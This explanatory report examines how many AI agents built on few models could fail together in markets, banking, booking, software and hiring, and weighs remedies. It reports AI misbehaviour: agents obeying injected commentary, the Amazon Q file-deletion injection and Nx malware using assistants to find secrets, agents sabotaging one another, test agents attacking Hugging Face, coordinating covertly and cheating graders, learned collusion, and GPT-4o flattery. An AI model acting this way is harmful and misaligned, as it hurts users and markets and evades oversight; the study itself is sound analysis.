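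The agents did herd when Hansen and Lee told them that herding was the best choice. With that guidance, they followed the crowd in 47 percent of decisions in the uncertain-news version, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. A firm building a trading agent would want that improvement, so agents in real use may herd more than agents without such guidance do in a laboratory.

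Changing the color labels on the hints also led to errors. The original hints were white for good and blue for bad. Switching to green for good and red for bad made little difference, but with red for good and green for bad, the agents did the opposite of their hints in a quarter of all decisions. Claude 3.5 accounted for these errors, getting every decision wrong. Llama 3 sometimes bought regardless of its hint, and in some of those cases it was following the crowd. Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four models, was unaffected, so newer models may not have this weakness.

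The Claude 3.5 agents all made the same error without copying one another. They also acted alike in the original game because they did the same arithmetic. When the price was 30 in one round, every Claude 3.5 agent chose not to trade on a bad hint, because each valued the asset at exactly 30. Agents can therefore act alike without ever herding. Hansen and Lee say that they did not set out to study reliance on the same models. Agents may also be more alike in practice than in their game, which gives each agent its own hint.

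### When the common information is right

Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which AI agents trade alongside traders who buy and sell at random. In any one run, all the agents use the same model. The market has one stock, whose true value starts at $100, jumps to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds and drops to $90 after two-thirds. The agents see recent prices and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value.

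The more AI agents there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. When all the traders were AI agents, the pricing error averaged about $1.33 with a small Gemini model, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Gemini model had the lowest general ability scores of the three but kept the price most accurate, because it placed the largest orders in response to a given error.

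Large orders help only if the market can absorb them. Suppose the true value jumps from $100 to $120 and every agent buys in proportion to the gap it sees. Under the price rule that Ross and colleagues use, the result depends on how much of the gap their combined orders close in one round:

| Part of the gap closed per round | Price in the next three rounds |
|---|---|
| Half | $110, $115, $117.50 |
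| One and a half times | $130, $115, $122.50 |
| Two and a half times | $150, $75, $187.50 |

In the last row, the agents all know the true value and always trade in the right direction, but together they push the price further from it each round. Their orders are no larger for a given gap than in the first row, but the market is five times thinner. Real agents might notice the swings and trade less, and they would eventually run out of cash or shares. Ross and colleagues report that AI agents made their market more accurate on average but more unstable at its worst moments.

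### When the common information is wrong

Ross and colleagues then had every agent also read eight pieces of market commentary in each round. When the comments were mixed, the agents still kept the price more accurate than random traders did. When all eight claimed that the estimate of the share's value was 25 to 30 percent too high, the average price error with only AI agents trading was five to seven times as large as with only random traders.

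The comments also instructed the agents to trade on the lower value, so part of the result comes from the agents following instructions. If the true value is $120 and the agents accept a figure of $87, they will sell whenever the price is above $87 and buy whenever it is below. The market will then settle near $87, below the true value, even though the agents are following the instructions competently.

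The details fit this explanation fairly well. With mixed comments, every order moved the price towards the true value. With the misleading ones, 54 percent of Haiku's orders did so, 68 percent of Gemini's and 42 percent of Sonnet's. If agents held the price near a false value, about half their orders would move it towards the true value, because purchases would push it closer and sales would push it away. Rerunning the experiment with the false claim but without the instruction would show how much of the error came from poor judgement.

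This kind of obedience would still be dangerous in a real market, where anyone can publish a comment. But the simulation left out traders with money and a better source of information, who are the most likely to limit the damage. If the share is worth $120 and costs $87, they can expect to make $33 on each one they buy.

Each run used only one model, so the experiment also can't show whether a mixture of models would have done better. A mixture of these three seems unlikely to have done better, because each went wrong when it read the same comments.

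### Advice agents with the same risk rules

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* reaches a different conclusion about what makes agents sell together. Its simulated wealth-management agents trade 20 large American shares, with price movements resampled from 1990 to 2022. Each agent forms views on the shares and adjusts its client's holdings. An automatic risk check follows every day. Half the agents sell when volatility exceeds a target, and 30 percent halve their clients' holdings after a loss of 15 percent.

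The main measure is how far the agents' own trading lowers the market over five days, in the worst 1 percent of cases. The drop was 0.62 percent when agents managed 1 percent of the market, 1.41 percent when they managed 5 percent and 2.16 percent when they managed 15 percent. It grows roughly with the square root of the agents' share, as expected from a model that assumes a square-root law of price impact.

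The paper compares these agents with an older kind of automated adviser that uses the same views but reviews each client only once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The agents' effect on the market was 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as the older adviser's. At a 5 percent share, the estimate was 1.82, give or take 0.79, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. The older adviser reviews about a quarter of its clients in any five trading days. If a fall in the market means that every client should sell, the adviser sells for only that quarter in those five days, while the agents sell for all of their clients. Under the square-root law, selling about four times as much has about twice the impact. Most of the difference may therefore come from the staggered review dates, and little from the use of AI.

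The rules respond more to a sharp market fall than to a slow one. The paper replayed past crises with agents managing 10 percent of the market. In the 2020 crash, the 20 shares lost about 40 percent, and the agents deepened the fall by another 8.6 percentage points. In 2008 they made the final low 1.5 percentage points shallower, because they sold early and bought again as volatility eased. The effect would be hard to spot in ordinary statistics such as annual volatility, which was 19.7 percent with agents managing 15 percent of the market and 19.5 percent without them.

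### Why the number of providers made no difference

Market-wide selling in the simulation fell slightly when more clients relied on the same model provider. Several of the simulation's assumptions make this result likely, even though it seems to contradict the fear of monoculture.

The agents are simple formulas rather than language models, and their views are mostly about which shares to prefer. An agent that favors ten of the twenty shares moves money into them from the other ten. If a million clients' agents have the same view, they crowd into the same ten shares, but little money leaves the market as a whole. In the paper's simulations, giving views more influence raised the agents' largest effects on single shares from 3.9 to 4.85 percent but hardly changed their effect on the whole market.

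The risk rules, by contrast, are nearly the same for everyone. Agents from every provider use the same volatility estimate. Cautious clients have lower volatility targets than bold ones, but they also keep less of their money in shares, and the two differences cancel out. For example, a client with 30 percent in shares has a target of 6 percent, and a client with 90 percent in shares has a target of 18 percent. Both portfolios reach their targets when market volatility is 20 percent, so both clients' agents start to sell at about the same time. Dividing the clients among ten providers can't change this, because the providers don't influence the rules.

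In reality, if a client asks an agent to keep the portfolio safe, the model itself may choose the volatility target and the point at which to sell. Agents that share a model could then end up with the same rules. The simulation doesn't allow for this.

The square-root law explains less. It may account for the slight fall in selling, because replacing it with a linear law made the link between concentration and selling weaker and statistically indistinguishable from zero. But concentration did not increase selling under the linear law either.

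Another test in the same paper shows how much depends on the kind of view that agents share. For five days, some agents received a falsely pessimistic view of future returns:

| Agents that received the false view | Largest fall it caused |
|---|---|
| Clients of one provider with 10% of the market for agents | 0.19% |
| Clients of one provider with 40% | 0.67% |
| Clients of one provider with 80% | 1.05% |
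| All agents, five unequal providers | 1.22% |
| All agents, ten equal providers | 1.28% |

The size of the provider matters a lot here because the shared view makes agents sell shares in general rather than swap some for others. When every agent receives the false view, the number of providers hardly matters.

### Faster exits

Crises could also become more likely simply because AI agents can leave a market faster than people. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) shows this in a model where each trader chooses whether to stay or "run", for instance by selling. Staying costs c, and pays b if no crisis occurs. Running has no cost or payoff. A crisis occurs if too many traders run, and a stronger market can withstand more of them running.

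People who decide to run succeed only with probability p, because they may be too slow. AI agents always succeed. If AI agents make up a share μ of all traders, a crisis occurs when the market's strength is below

threshold = (c / b) × [(1 − μ) × p + μ]

Suppose staying costs $4 and pays $10, and people who try to run succeed half the time. The threshold is 20 percent if all traders are people, 30 percent if half are AI agents and 40 percent if all are AI agents. A market with a strength of 25 percent would survive with only human traders, but not if half the traders were AI agents. This can happen even if the agents make no mistakes and don't share a model.

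Similarity has a separate effect in the model. Traders with very accurate private information tend to either nearly all run or nearly all stay. If they rely mainly on the same public information, the same facts can lead to either outcome, because each trader does what it expects the others to do.

Agents that act alike could prevent a crisis as well as cause one. In his slides, Danielsson describes AI that stays in the market, and perhaps buys, as a stabilising force. He also describes how agents could coordinate without communicating. One withdraws, the price moves, and others treat the move as information and follow. He expects reliance on the same few models to make a joint exit more likely, whereas people differ more and so steady the market.

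Hansen and Lee's results are some evidence against that last point, since their agents ignored the trades meant to influence them. But those agents knew only about an asset's value. They had no debts and no reason to fear that others would close their positions first.

Danielsson and Uthemann predict that crises which once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. This is plausible, given the flash crash of 2010, but it doesn't follow from their formula. Traders in the model all decide at once, and speed affects only their chance of getting out. The model also treats the cost of staying and the market's strength as fixed. If lenders or market makers knew that many traders could leave instantly, they might hold more cash or offer less liquidity from the start.

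Danielsson and Uthemann also expect AI to be least reliable in a crisis. Models learn from past data, but each crisis unfolds differently, and the data can't show how officials will respond to the next one. A firm that has trusted its AI through years of ordinary trading may discover its limits only during a crisis. Human traders have the same problem, but they may not all have the same gaps in their knowledge.

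### Algorithms that learn to move prices together

The agents considered so far cause harm by accident. Research by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji suggests that trading algorithms could also learn to cause harm because it is profitable. In a 2026 paper, Goldstein summarises two of their studies, both still in progress.

Their algorithms use Q-learning, not language models. Each program starts without a trading strategy and keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. It usually chooses the action with the best record, sometimes tries another, and updates the table after each result.

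In the study on collusion, several of these algorithms received information about an asset's value. Each could earn the most in the short run by trading heavily, but if they all did, they would move the price and reduce everyone's profits. The algorithms often learned to trade less, as a cartel would, without communicating.

The agents colluded for different reasons depending on how much random trading there was. When there was little, they learned that if one of them traded more aggressively, the price would move noticeably and the others would respond by trading aggressively too. When there was a lot, they gave up on aggressive strategies after a few unlucky losses. Goldstein calls this second behavior "artificial stupidity". At intermediate levels they didn't collude. When they colluded, the market became less liquid and prices revealed less about the asset's value.

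*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, by the same three researchers, gives the algorithms some ability to anticipate the effects of their actions. The market also includes trend-following traders and traders who try to correct wrong prices but have limited money. After good news, the algorithms bought together and pushed the price above the asset's true value. The trend-following traders then bought too, and the algorithms sold to them before the price fell back.

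In this case, prices become unstable because the algorithms succeed. Testing one algorithm alone would not reveal the strategy, since it works only if others join in. The strategy also depends on trend-followers, and real ones might leave or change their methods if they lost money often enough.

Goldstein argues that results from such simulations should apply to real markets, because an algorithm cannot detect whether it is in a laboratory. That answers the objection that people behave differently when researchers are watching. But a real market has more competitors than the simulated one, those competitors change their strategies, and an algorithm may not get enough practice under stable conditions to learn such a scheme. The results also don't show that language models would learn it, since these models start with general knowledge and instructions instead of an empty table.

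### Agreement that appears only under stress

*Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (Qiu and Han, 2026) suggests that two agents that disagree on most days could still fail on the same day if their internal representations of the market are similar.

In this model, an agent makes a forecast in two steps. It first turns raw market data into a set of features, called its representation, and then weights each feature. For example, two agents might both summarise a share by its recent trend and its price relative to earnings. One gives more weight to the trend and the other to the price relative to earnings, so they often disagree. If the next crisis begins with lenders demanding their money back, both will miss it, because neither has a feature that measures borrowing.

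Qiu and Han derive a limit on how far two forecasts can differ:

difference in forecasts ≤ C₁ × difference in weights + C₂ × difference in representations

C₁ and C₂ are constants. The limit tightens as representations become more alike, but agents with very different weights can still disagree widely. The formula is therefore consistent with their idea but does not prove it.

Qiu and Han's draft proposes a good test but reports no results from it. The test would compare two groups of simulated agents. In calm conditions, forecasts would vary as much within one group as within the other, but only one group's agents would have similar representations. If that group sold together more often after a large shock, comparing forecasts made in calm conditions would be a poor way to measure the danger of agents selling together.

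Tests of language models on ordinary questions may likewise not show how much agents would agree in the rare conditions where agreement is dangerous.

### Models, information or rules

Researchers disagree about which kind of similarity is most dangerous. Danielsson emphasises shared models, because institutions that use the same few models will interpret events in the same way. Ross and colleagues found the largest errors when agents read the same false information, and they doubt that using more providers would help much. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, most of the market-wide selling came from automatic rules. Varying those rules reduced the selling, but adding providers did not.

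The evidence on rules is the strongest, partly because it doesn't depend on simulations. Portfolio insurance in 1987 and the volatility products of 2018 produced simultaneous orders without any AI. The evidence on information is reasonably good, though the instruction in the misleading comments may exaggerate the effect. The case against shared models is weaker at the level of a whole market, because none of these simulations compared a market that used language models from several companies with a market that used only one.

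The effects of shared information, similar models and automatic rules may also be hard to separate, because all three can contribute to a single sell-off. Suppose a false report says that a large chipmaker has lost its main customer. Every agent reads it, and most of their models judge it serious, so those agents sell. Volatility rises, which triggers automatic rules that sell shares even for clients whose agents had dismissed the report. If the models had disagreed more, some agents would have bought, volatility would have risen less and fewer rules would have been triggered. Researchers who change only the rules will attribute the whole improvement to the rules.

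Much also depends on how much firms let their agents decide. As long as people write the risk rules, similar rules can cause trouble even if firms use many different models. If agents begin to set their own limits, the rules could be alike because the agents share a model.

*Project Logos* (2026), a collaboration between the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, will compare language models that manage simulated portfolios with managers that follow fixed rules. It will examine how the models interpret information and respond to limits over time, and which conditions make their decisions more or less alike. In June 2026 BIS listed the project as ongoing and gave no results.

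## Shared environments outside finance

Share prices link funds that have no direct dealings with one another, but most AI agents work without a shared price, on tasks such as paying bills, booking tables, repairing software and sorting job applications. Whether these agents can harm one another depends on what connects them, what runs short when they all act at once, whether one agent's action makes the next agent more likely to do the same, and whether anyone can undo the result.

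### Bank deposits and payments

Bank deposits are the closest parallel to trading. A bank keeps only part of its customers' money in cash, so it can't repay everyone at once, and each withdrawal gives the remaining customers more reason to withdraw. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank took out $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. They had asked for another $100 billion by the next day, when regulators closed the bank. Many of the customers were technology firms that talked to one another and had deposits far above the government's insurance limit. AI agents had no known part in the run.

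Agents that manage people's savings could start a bank run just by moving money to a better interest rate at the same time. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of deposits and $1.5 billion in cash, and a rival offers half a percentage point more interest. Customers who move money by hand might withdraw $300 million over a month, which gives the bank time to raise its own rate. If agents control a fifth of the deposits and all switch on the same evening, they withdraw $2 billion, and the bank has to sell investments by morning, perhaps at a loss that alarms its other customers. Deposit insurance would reassure those customers, but an insured saver's agent would still have a reason to move the money.

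Ordinary payments involve less feedback. An agent that pays an invoice twice doesn't make other agents more likely to do so. Banks are an exception, because some wait for incoming money before sending their own payments, and if enough wait, payments stall. Whether anyone can undo a mistaken payment depends on the method. A card company can reverse a disputed charge weeks later, but an instant transfer is usually final within seconds.

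### Shopping and booking

Agents that buy or book things compete for stock, seats and website capacity. Suppose a restaurant has 100 tables and 90 parties want one on Saturday. If each party's agent reserves one table, every party gets a table. If 40 of the agents also try to reserve a spare in case plans change, the agents request 130 tables in total, and some parties find the restaurant full. Next time, those parties' agents may book earlier and reserve spares too. But cancelling is easy, so the harm rarely lasts beyond the evening.

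Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar shortage. Agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Requests were free, so no rising price discouraged the agents from repeating them. This may have been feedback, with agents making more requests as others crowded them out, or the agents may all have chosen the same aggressive method at the start.

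A case from 2011 shows feedback more clearly, although it involved simple pricing programs rather than AI agents. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers asking more than $1 million each for a textbook about flies. Once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other seller's program then set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Together the rules raised both prices by about 27 percent a day, and ten days later the more expensive copy was listed at $23.7 million. Each rise was larger than the one before, which happens when feedback strength is above 1.

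The two programs followed opposite rules, one undercutting its rival and the other charging more, so agents don't have to be alike to create a feedback loop. Either rule would have passed a test against a seller with a fixed price. The loop did little damage because nobody had to buy the book, whereas a fund that gets a margin call has to sell.

### Software maintenance

Programmers build on packages of code that other people maintain, so one change can reach thousands of products. The scarce resources are computing capacity and code reviewers' time. Code is easy to restore because programmers keep earlier versions, but nobody can make a leaked password secret again, and deleted data may be gone for good.

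Anthropic found that copies of one model easily get in each other's way. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them chose the same name for their separate lines of work. In another experiment, three agents each had orders to translate the same program into a different programming language, and none knew about the others. They quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Each attack gave the victims a reason to respond more forcefully. This feedback arose from conflicting orders rather than from a shared mistake.

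The outcome depended on the model. With the recent Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the experiment, so smaller conflicts of this kind probably happen already.

Ordinary software has produced feedback on a much larger scale, without prices, borrowed money or AI. On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing company, made one of its main databases unreachable for nearly three hours. According to Amazon, once the database recovered, the system that manages the servers it rents out had a huge number of connections to renew. Many attempts expired before the system could complete them and went back into the queue, which kept the system overloaded. Engineers had to hold back new work and restart machines, and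 the system caught up about three hours after the database had recovered.

### Hiring

In hiring, employers and applicants can both use agents, and recruiters' attention is scarce. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, each at a different employer, and each person sends 10 applications. Each employer receives 100 applications, and each applicant has a 10 percent chance of a job. If agents make applying so easy that everyone sends 20, employers have twice as much to read, and each applicant's chance is still 10 percent. But someone who goes back to sending 10 while the others send 20 has only about a 5 percent chance, so nobody wants to cut back first.

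This feedback is slow, and employers can end it by limiting applications. Mistakes by employers' agents may be harder to correct, because an employer's records don't distinguish a good applicant rejected by mistake from an unsuitable one. The applicant can apply elsewhere, but other employers' agents may make the same mistake if they use similar models.

| Setting | What links the agents | What runs short | Does one action prompt more? | Can people undo it? |
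|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading with borrowed money | Prices | Buyers | Yes, within seconds | Rarely |
| Bank deposits | The bank's cash | Cash | Yes, within hours | Not once the bank has failed |
| Payments | Banks and payment networks | Cash at banks | Seldom | Card payments usually, instant transfers rarely |
| Shopping and booking | Shops and websites | Stock, seats, website capacity | Sometimes, through hoarding and repeated requests | Usually |
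| Software maintenance | Shared code and servers | Reviewers' time, computing capacity | Sometimes, through repeated requests and conflicting changes | Code yes, leaked secrets no |
| Hiring | The same jobs and applicants | Recruiters' attention | Yes, over weeks | Partly, if anyone notices |

### A faulty update without feedback

On 19 July 2024, many computers failed at once without any feedback between them. CrowdStrike, a security company, had sent out an update to its program that watches computers for attacks. The update made the Windows version look for a 21st piece of data where there were only 20, and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that this happened on 8.5 million computers. These were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but airlines, banks and hospitals depended on them.

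The faulty update crashed each computer directly, and no crash caused another. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, and computers that were switched off throughout that time were generally safe. The damage lasted much longer because many of the crashed computers couldn't download a correction, and someone had to repair them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling system couldn't catch up with the changes. In that sense, limited capacity made the disruption worse, but inside one airline rather than among CrowdStrike's customers.

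### Worse answers for many users at once

A shared component can also change behaviour without stopping anything. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI wrote that its tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

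OpenAI released the update on 25 April, began withdrawing it on the 28th, and finished about a day later. No regulator could have corrected every quantitative fund that quickly in August 2007. But withdrawing the update couldn't undo what people had already done on the model's advice. The case is also weak evidence about agents, because ChatGPT was mostly answering questions and its users had little effect on one another.

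Although a provider can change every copy of its model, it can't necessarily see what all of them are doing, so it may not find such faults quickly. Simon Willison's blog post *Anthropic* quotes the company's explanation that three bugs "intermittently degraded Claude's response quality" between August and early September 2025. Anthropic also said that its privacy rules had made the bugs harder to trace by limiting which conversations its engineers could see.

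### Three providers down on one morning

Complete outages are easier to notice, and they have become common. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) reports the number of days on which an AI service drew more than ten times its usual number of user complaints. Four major services had 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Growth in the number of users probably explains part of the increase.

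Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that it is unusual for several providers to fail at once. On 3 September 2026, Claude began returning errors at about 6:23 a.m. Pacific time, Grok at 6:30 and ChatGPT at 7:43. All three recovered within hours. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* points out that separate failures at the same time can hurt a business much as a shared failure would. An Anthropic customer who kept ChatGPT as a backup had neither for part of that morning.

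The providers have not confirmed a common cause, but two kinds of link are possible. One is a shared component. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceXAI, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*. Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue" but did not say whose infrastructure it was.

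The other possible link is feedback. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* mentions a suggestion from social media that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT. Suppose three services each receive 100 requests a second and can handle 140. If one fails and its customers divide evenly between the other two, each gets 150 requests a second and may fail as well. Agents that switch providers automatically would cause this faster than people would.

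OpenAI attributed its outage to a routing error. Heavy traffic can expose such an error, but the error doesn't require a rush of new users, so the three outages may have been partly or wholly a coincidence. OpenAI's traffic figures for the hour before 7:43 would help settle the question.

### One hostile input, many agents

An attacker can cause a common failure on purpose. In July 2025 someone slipped instructions into an update of Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant with nearly a million installations, telling it to delete users' files and online resources. The instructions didn't run because of a mistake in the attacker's code, and Amazon reported no harm to customers. The next month, attackers hid malicious code in Nx, a popular programming tool. On some victims' computers, the code used AI assistants to help search for passwords and other secrets. It stole credentials from more than a thousand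 accounts, though not always with an assistant's help.

In both cases the attacker reached many victims through one piece of software, without the affected assistants having to infect one another. Hammond and colleagues describe simulations in which agents do infect one another. In one, a single manipulated image spread among as many as a million agents through their normal exchanges, and the number of rounds of exchanges required grew only with the logarithm of the population. If the number of affected agents doubles each round, 20 rounds are enough to reach a million.

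Harmful behaviour may spread less easily in real populations of agents. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, cites a 2026 study that found this spread easy to prevent at present, though he suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate. Newer models also seem harder to fool. Anthropic had agents choose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to about 62 percent, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent.

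### The nearest thing to a cascade

No feedback cascade among AI agents in ordinary commercial use has been publicly documented. The nearest case occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR, a research institute that investigated, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days. METR also found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved.

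Some agents cited their peers' attacks as a reason to continue. If one agent's participation makes the next more likely to take part, the feedback is like that in a bank run. But Anderson cautions that nobody yet knows how strong the effect was. An agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it may have misbehaved anyway. Comparing them with similar agents that had no access to the board would show how much the messages mattered. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, so the result may not apply to customers' agents.

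Agents can also restrain one another. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which a group of agents worked on mathematical problems and could see one another's successful solutions. One agent found a way to cheat the grading system. Cheating emerged in the group without outside prompting, but other agents later challenged it, also without prompting.

The lack of documented cascades is only modest evidence that they don't happen. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, used an abandoned website to trade answers during a timed test, and that volunteers kept finding more such sites. OpenAI once cleared the message board without realising what it was. If providers can miss this kind of coordination among agents they are testing, a small cascade among customers'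 agents could easily go unnoticed.

### How agents differ from funds

Agents outside finance should be safer than the funds of 2007 in several ways. Most have no debts, so a loss doesn't force them to act. A booking agent that finds a restaurant full can wait or try another, and people can usually cancel what it has booked. Capacity can also grow. A cloud company can add servers, although a wholesaler may need weeks to get more coffee. If the model is at fault, the provider can replace it for everyone.

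A bad update can reach everyone as quickly as a good one. Each fund in 2007 decided for itself when to change its model, but a provider can change all its customers' agents overnight, often without knowing what those customers use them for.

Funds also knew each evening how much they had lost, but a business whose agent misreads contracts or rejects good applicants may not find out for months. Asking several agents to check one another may not help. If they share a mistake, they all reach the same answer with confidence, and none reports a problem. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that this looks like successful confirmation.

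Errors can also build up along a chain of agents. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite they tested whether the model could still answer factual questions about the original. Accuracy fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite, with no price or alarm to signal the decline. Newer models would probably lose less. An agent with access to someone's email, calendar and bank account could also carry an error from one system into another. No single operator can halt all the services such an agent uses in the way that a stock exchange can halt its own market.

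### Does the comparison with markets mislead?

A sceptic could still call the flash crash the wrong comparison. In the market episodes, falling prices led to more selling or drove buyers away. No such feedback occurred among the computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed or the people who used the flattering version of GPT-4o. Both were faults in widely used software, and engineers already know how to test updates and keep backups. Treating agents like traders could even do harm, for example if hospitals' agents were all halted for acting alike when they ordered more medicine at the start of an epidemic.

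Hammond and colleagues define a feedback loop as a system whose output becomes part of its input, so a loop can form without prices or debts. The Amazon outage and the textbook prices show that such loops occur outside finance. Hammond and colleagues worry most about speed, because competition pushes firms to use agents that act faster than people can supervise them. But they also acknowledge that most research on these instabilities has used small, abstract games and simple AI systems, and that they knew of no chaotic behaviour in today's most advanced systems.

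Nagaraj and Lee make a different reply, which is that a shared model can be dangerous even without feedback. They start from a formula for the harm to expect from one agent:

expected harm = chance of a harmful action × severity × number of people or accounts it reaches

Suppose an agent has a 0.1 percent chance each day of making a faulty payment that costs $500 in each of two accounts. The expected harm is $1 a day, or $1 million a day for a million agents. If the agents fail independently, about 1,000 of them fail each day and the total stays close to $1 million. If they fail only when their common model does, they all fail at once, so adding more agents doesn't spread the risk. The total is then zero on 999 days out of 1,000 and $1 billion on the remaining day.

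Banks hold capital against large losses, and later income can make up for money lost. Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents have no equivalent, because no reserve of money can recall a leaked medical record. They prove that detecting irreversible harm afterwards can't keep the risk within acceptable limits, but their proof assumes that no review can stop the harmful action in time. That assumption fits an instant transfer that nobody checks but not a large transfer that a bank holds for an hour, so whether their result applies depends partly on how people design the system around the agent.

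The sceptic is right that most of the failures so far came from shared faults rather than cascades. The comparison with markets works best for bank deposits and overloaded computer systems, and less well for payments and hiring. But being able to repair a shared model quickly helps little when its mistakes can't be seen or undone.

It also helps little if an attacker chooses when the failure happens. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, a faulty update arrives at random, but an attacker weighs the cost of an attack against what it could earn. If finding a flaw in an AI model costs $1 million and exploiting it earns $10 from each agent, an attack on 50,000 agents loses money, while an attack on a million agents makes a profit of $9 million. An AI model with more users therefore attracts more attackers, even if it is no easier to break.

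## Controls for many agents built on few models

An ordinary safeguard can stop one agent from paying a false invoice or placing an absurdly large order. It does little when thousands of agents make individually acceptable decisions at the same moment, or when an attacker exploits a flaw in one model to harm everyone who uses it. Those problems call for controls on the whole group of agents. The main candidates are using several providers, varying the rules that agents follow, releasing updates in stages, capping agents' total activity, halting agents, and keeping a way to work without them.

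### Tests in a simulated market

Nobody has tried most of these remedies on large numbers of real AI agents. The most detailed evidence comes from *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, which tested remedies on simulated wealth-management agents that managed 5 percent of the market. Each run with a remedy had a matching run without it that used the same clients, opinions and underlying market history. The table shows the effect on tail selling, the market fall that the agents cause in the worst five-day periods.

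| Remedy | Change in tail selling | Change in clients' yearly return, adjusted for risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of five unequal ones | +0.2% | +0.03 points |
| Advice that depends more on each client's situation | +6% | +0.41 points |
| Random noise added to each agent's views | +12% | −2.26 points |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% | +0.40 points |
| Varied risk settings | −52% | −0.02 points |
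| Participation breaker | −35% | 0 points |
| The last three together | −63% | +0.36 points |

Adding noise to make the agents less alike mostly made them change their decisions more often. At the strength shown, they replaced their portfolios about 11 times a year instead of once, and their clients paid the trading costs.

These results come from one model, in which simple formulas stand in for language models and no other trader tries to profit from the agents' habits. In that model, the combined remedy cut tail selling by 59 to 70 percent under 14 sets of assumptions. The cost to clients is much less certain. Under the same sets of assumptions, the estimates ranged from a loss of 1.03 percentage points a year to a gain of 2.73. None was statistically distinguishable from zero, but the simulation could have missed a fairly large cost.

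### Several providers

A business with a second provider can keep operating when the first has an outage. But if every business uses the same two providers, each is safer on its own while all of them depend on the same things, as with Wagner's banks after the asset swap.

Ten equal providers made no difference to tail selling because agents from every provider followed nearly the same risk rules. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* still recommends using a variety of models to reduce crowding in single shares, though its own tests give only weak support for this. Adding providers had no clear effect on how far single shares moved. It reduced the movement of prices relative to one another by about 5 percent when agents held strong views, but had no clear effect otherwise. Personal advice did better, with reductions of 10 to 15 percent.

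The better argument for using several providers is that it limits the damage when one is compromised. In the test described earlier, a false view fed to a provider with 80 percent of the agents' market lowered share prices by 1.05 percent, compared with 0.19 percent for a provider with 10 percent of the market.

But ten providers give attackers ten targets. Suppose each provider has a 1 percent chance of being compromised in any year. A single provider serving everyone would cause a fall of about 1.2 percent once a century, while ten equal providers would cause a fall of 0.19 percent about once a decade. With ten, the average yearly damage is about one and a half times as high, but the typical incident is less than a sixth as bad. This trade-off is worthwhile if large falls do disproportionate harm, for instance by setting off margin calls, but not if small providers have weaker security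 or all ten rent computers from the same company.

### Different thresholds and slower trades

Suppose a thousand agents all sell when market volatility reaches 20 percent. If their owners spread the thresholds between 14 and 26 percent, a rise from 18 to 21 percent triggers only about a quarter of them. A large enough shock would still trigger them all, as with trading firms' automatic pauses.

Which remedy works better depends on the selling rule. When every simulated agent followed a volatility target, varying the settings cut tail selling by 65 percent and spreading trades over five days cut it by 19 percent. When every agent instead halved its holdings after a large loss, slower trading cut tail selling by 34 percent, and varied settings had no clear effect. A likely reason is that all agents respond to the same volatility signal, however slowly they trade, whereas they take large losses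 at different times because their clients hold different amounts of shares. Each large loss then causes one big sale.

Part of the benefit of slower trading may come from how the simulation measures it. If an agent spreads a sale evenly over ten days, only half of the sale falls within any five-day window, so a five-day measure improves even if prices end up just as low. The replays of past crises avoid this problem because they measure the largest price fall that agents caused at any point in the episode. The combined remedy reduced this fall by 62 percent on average.

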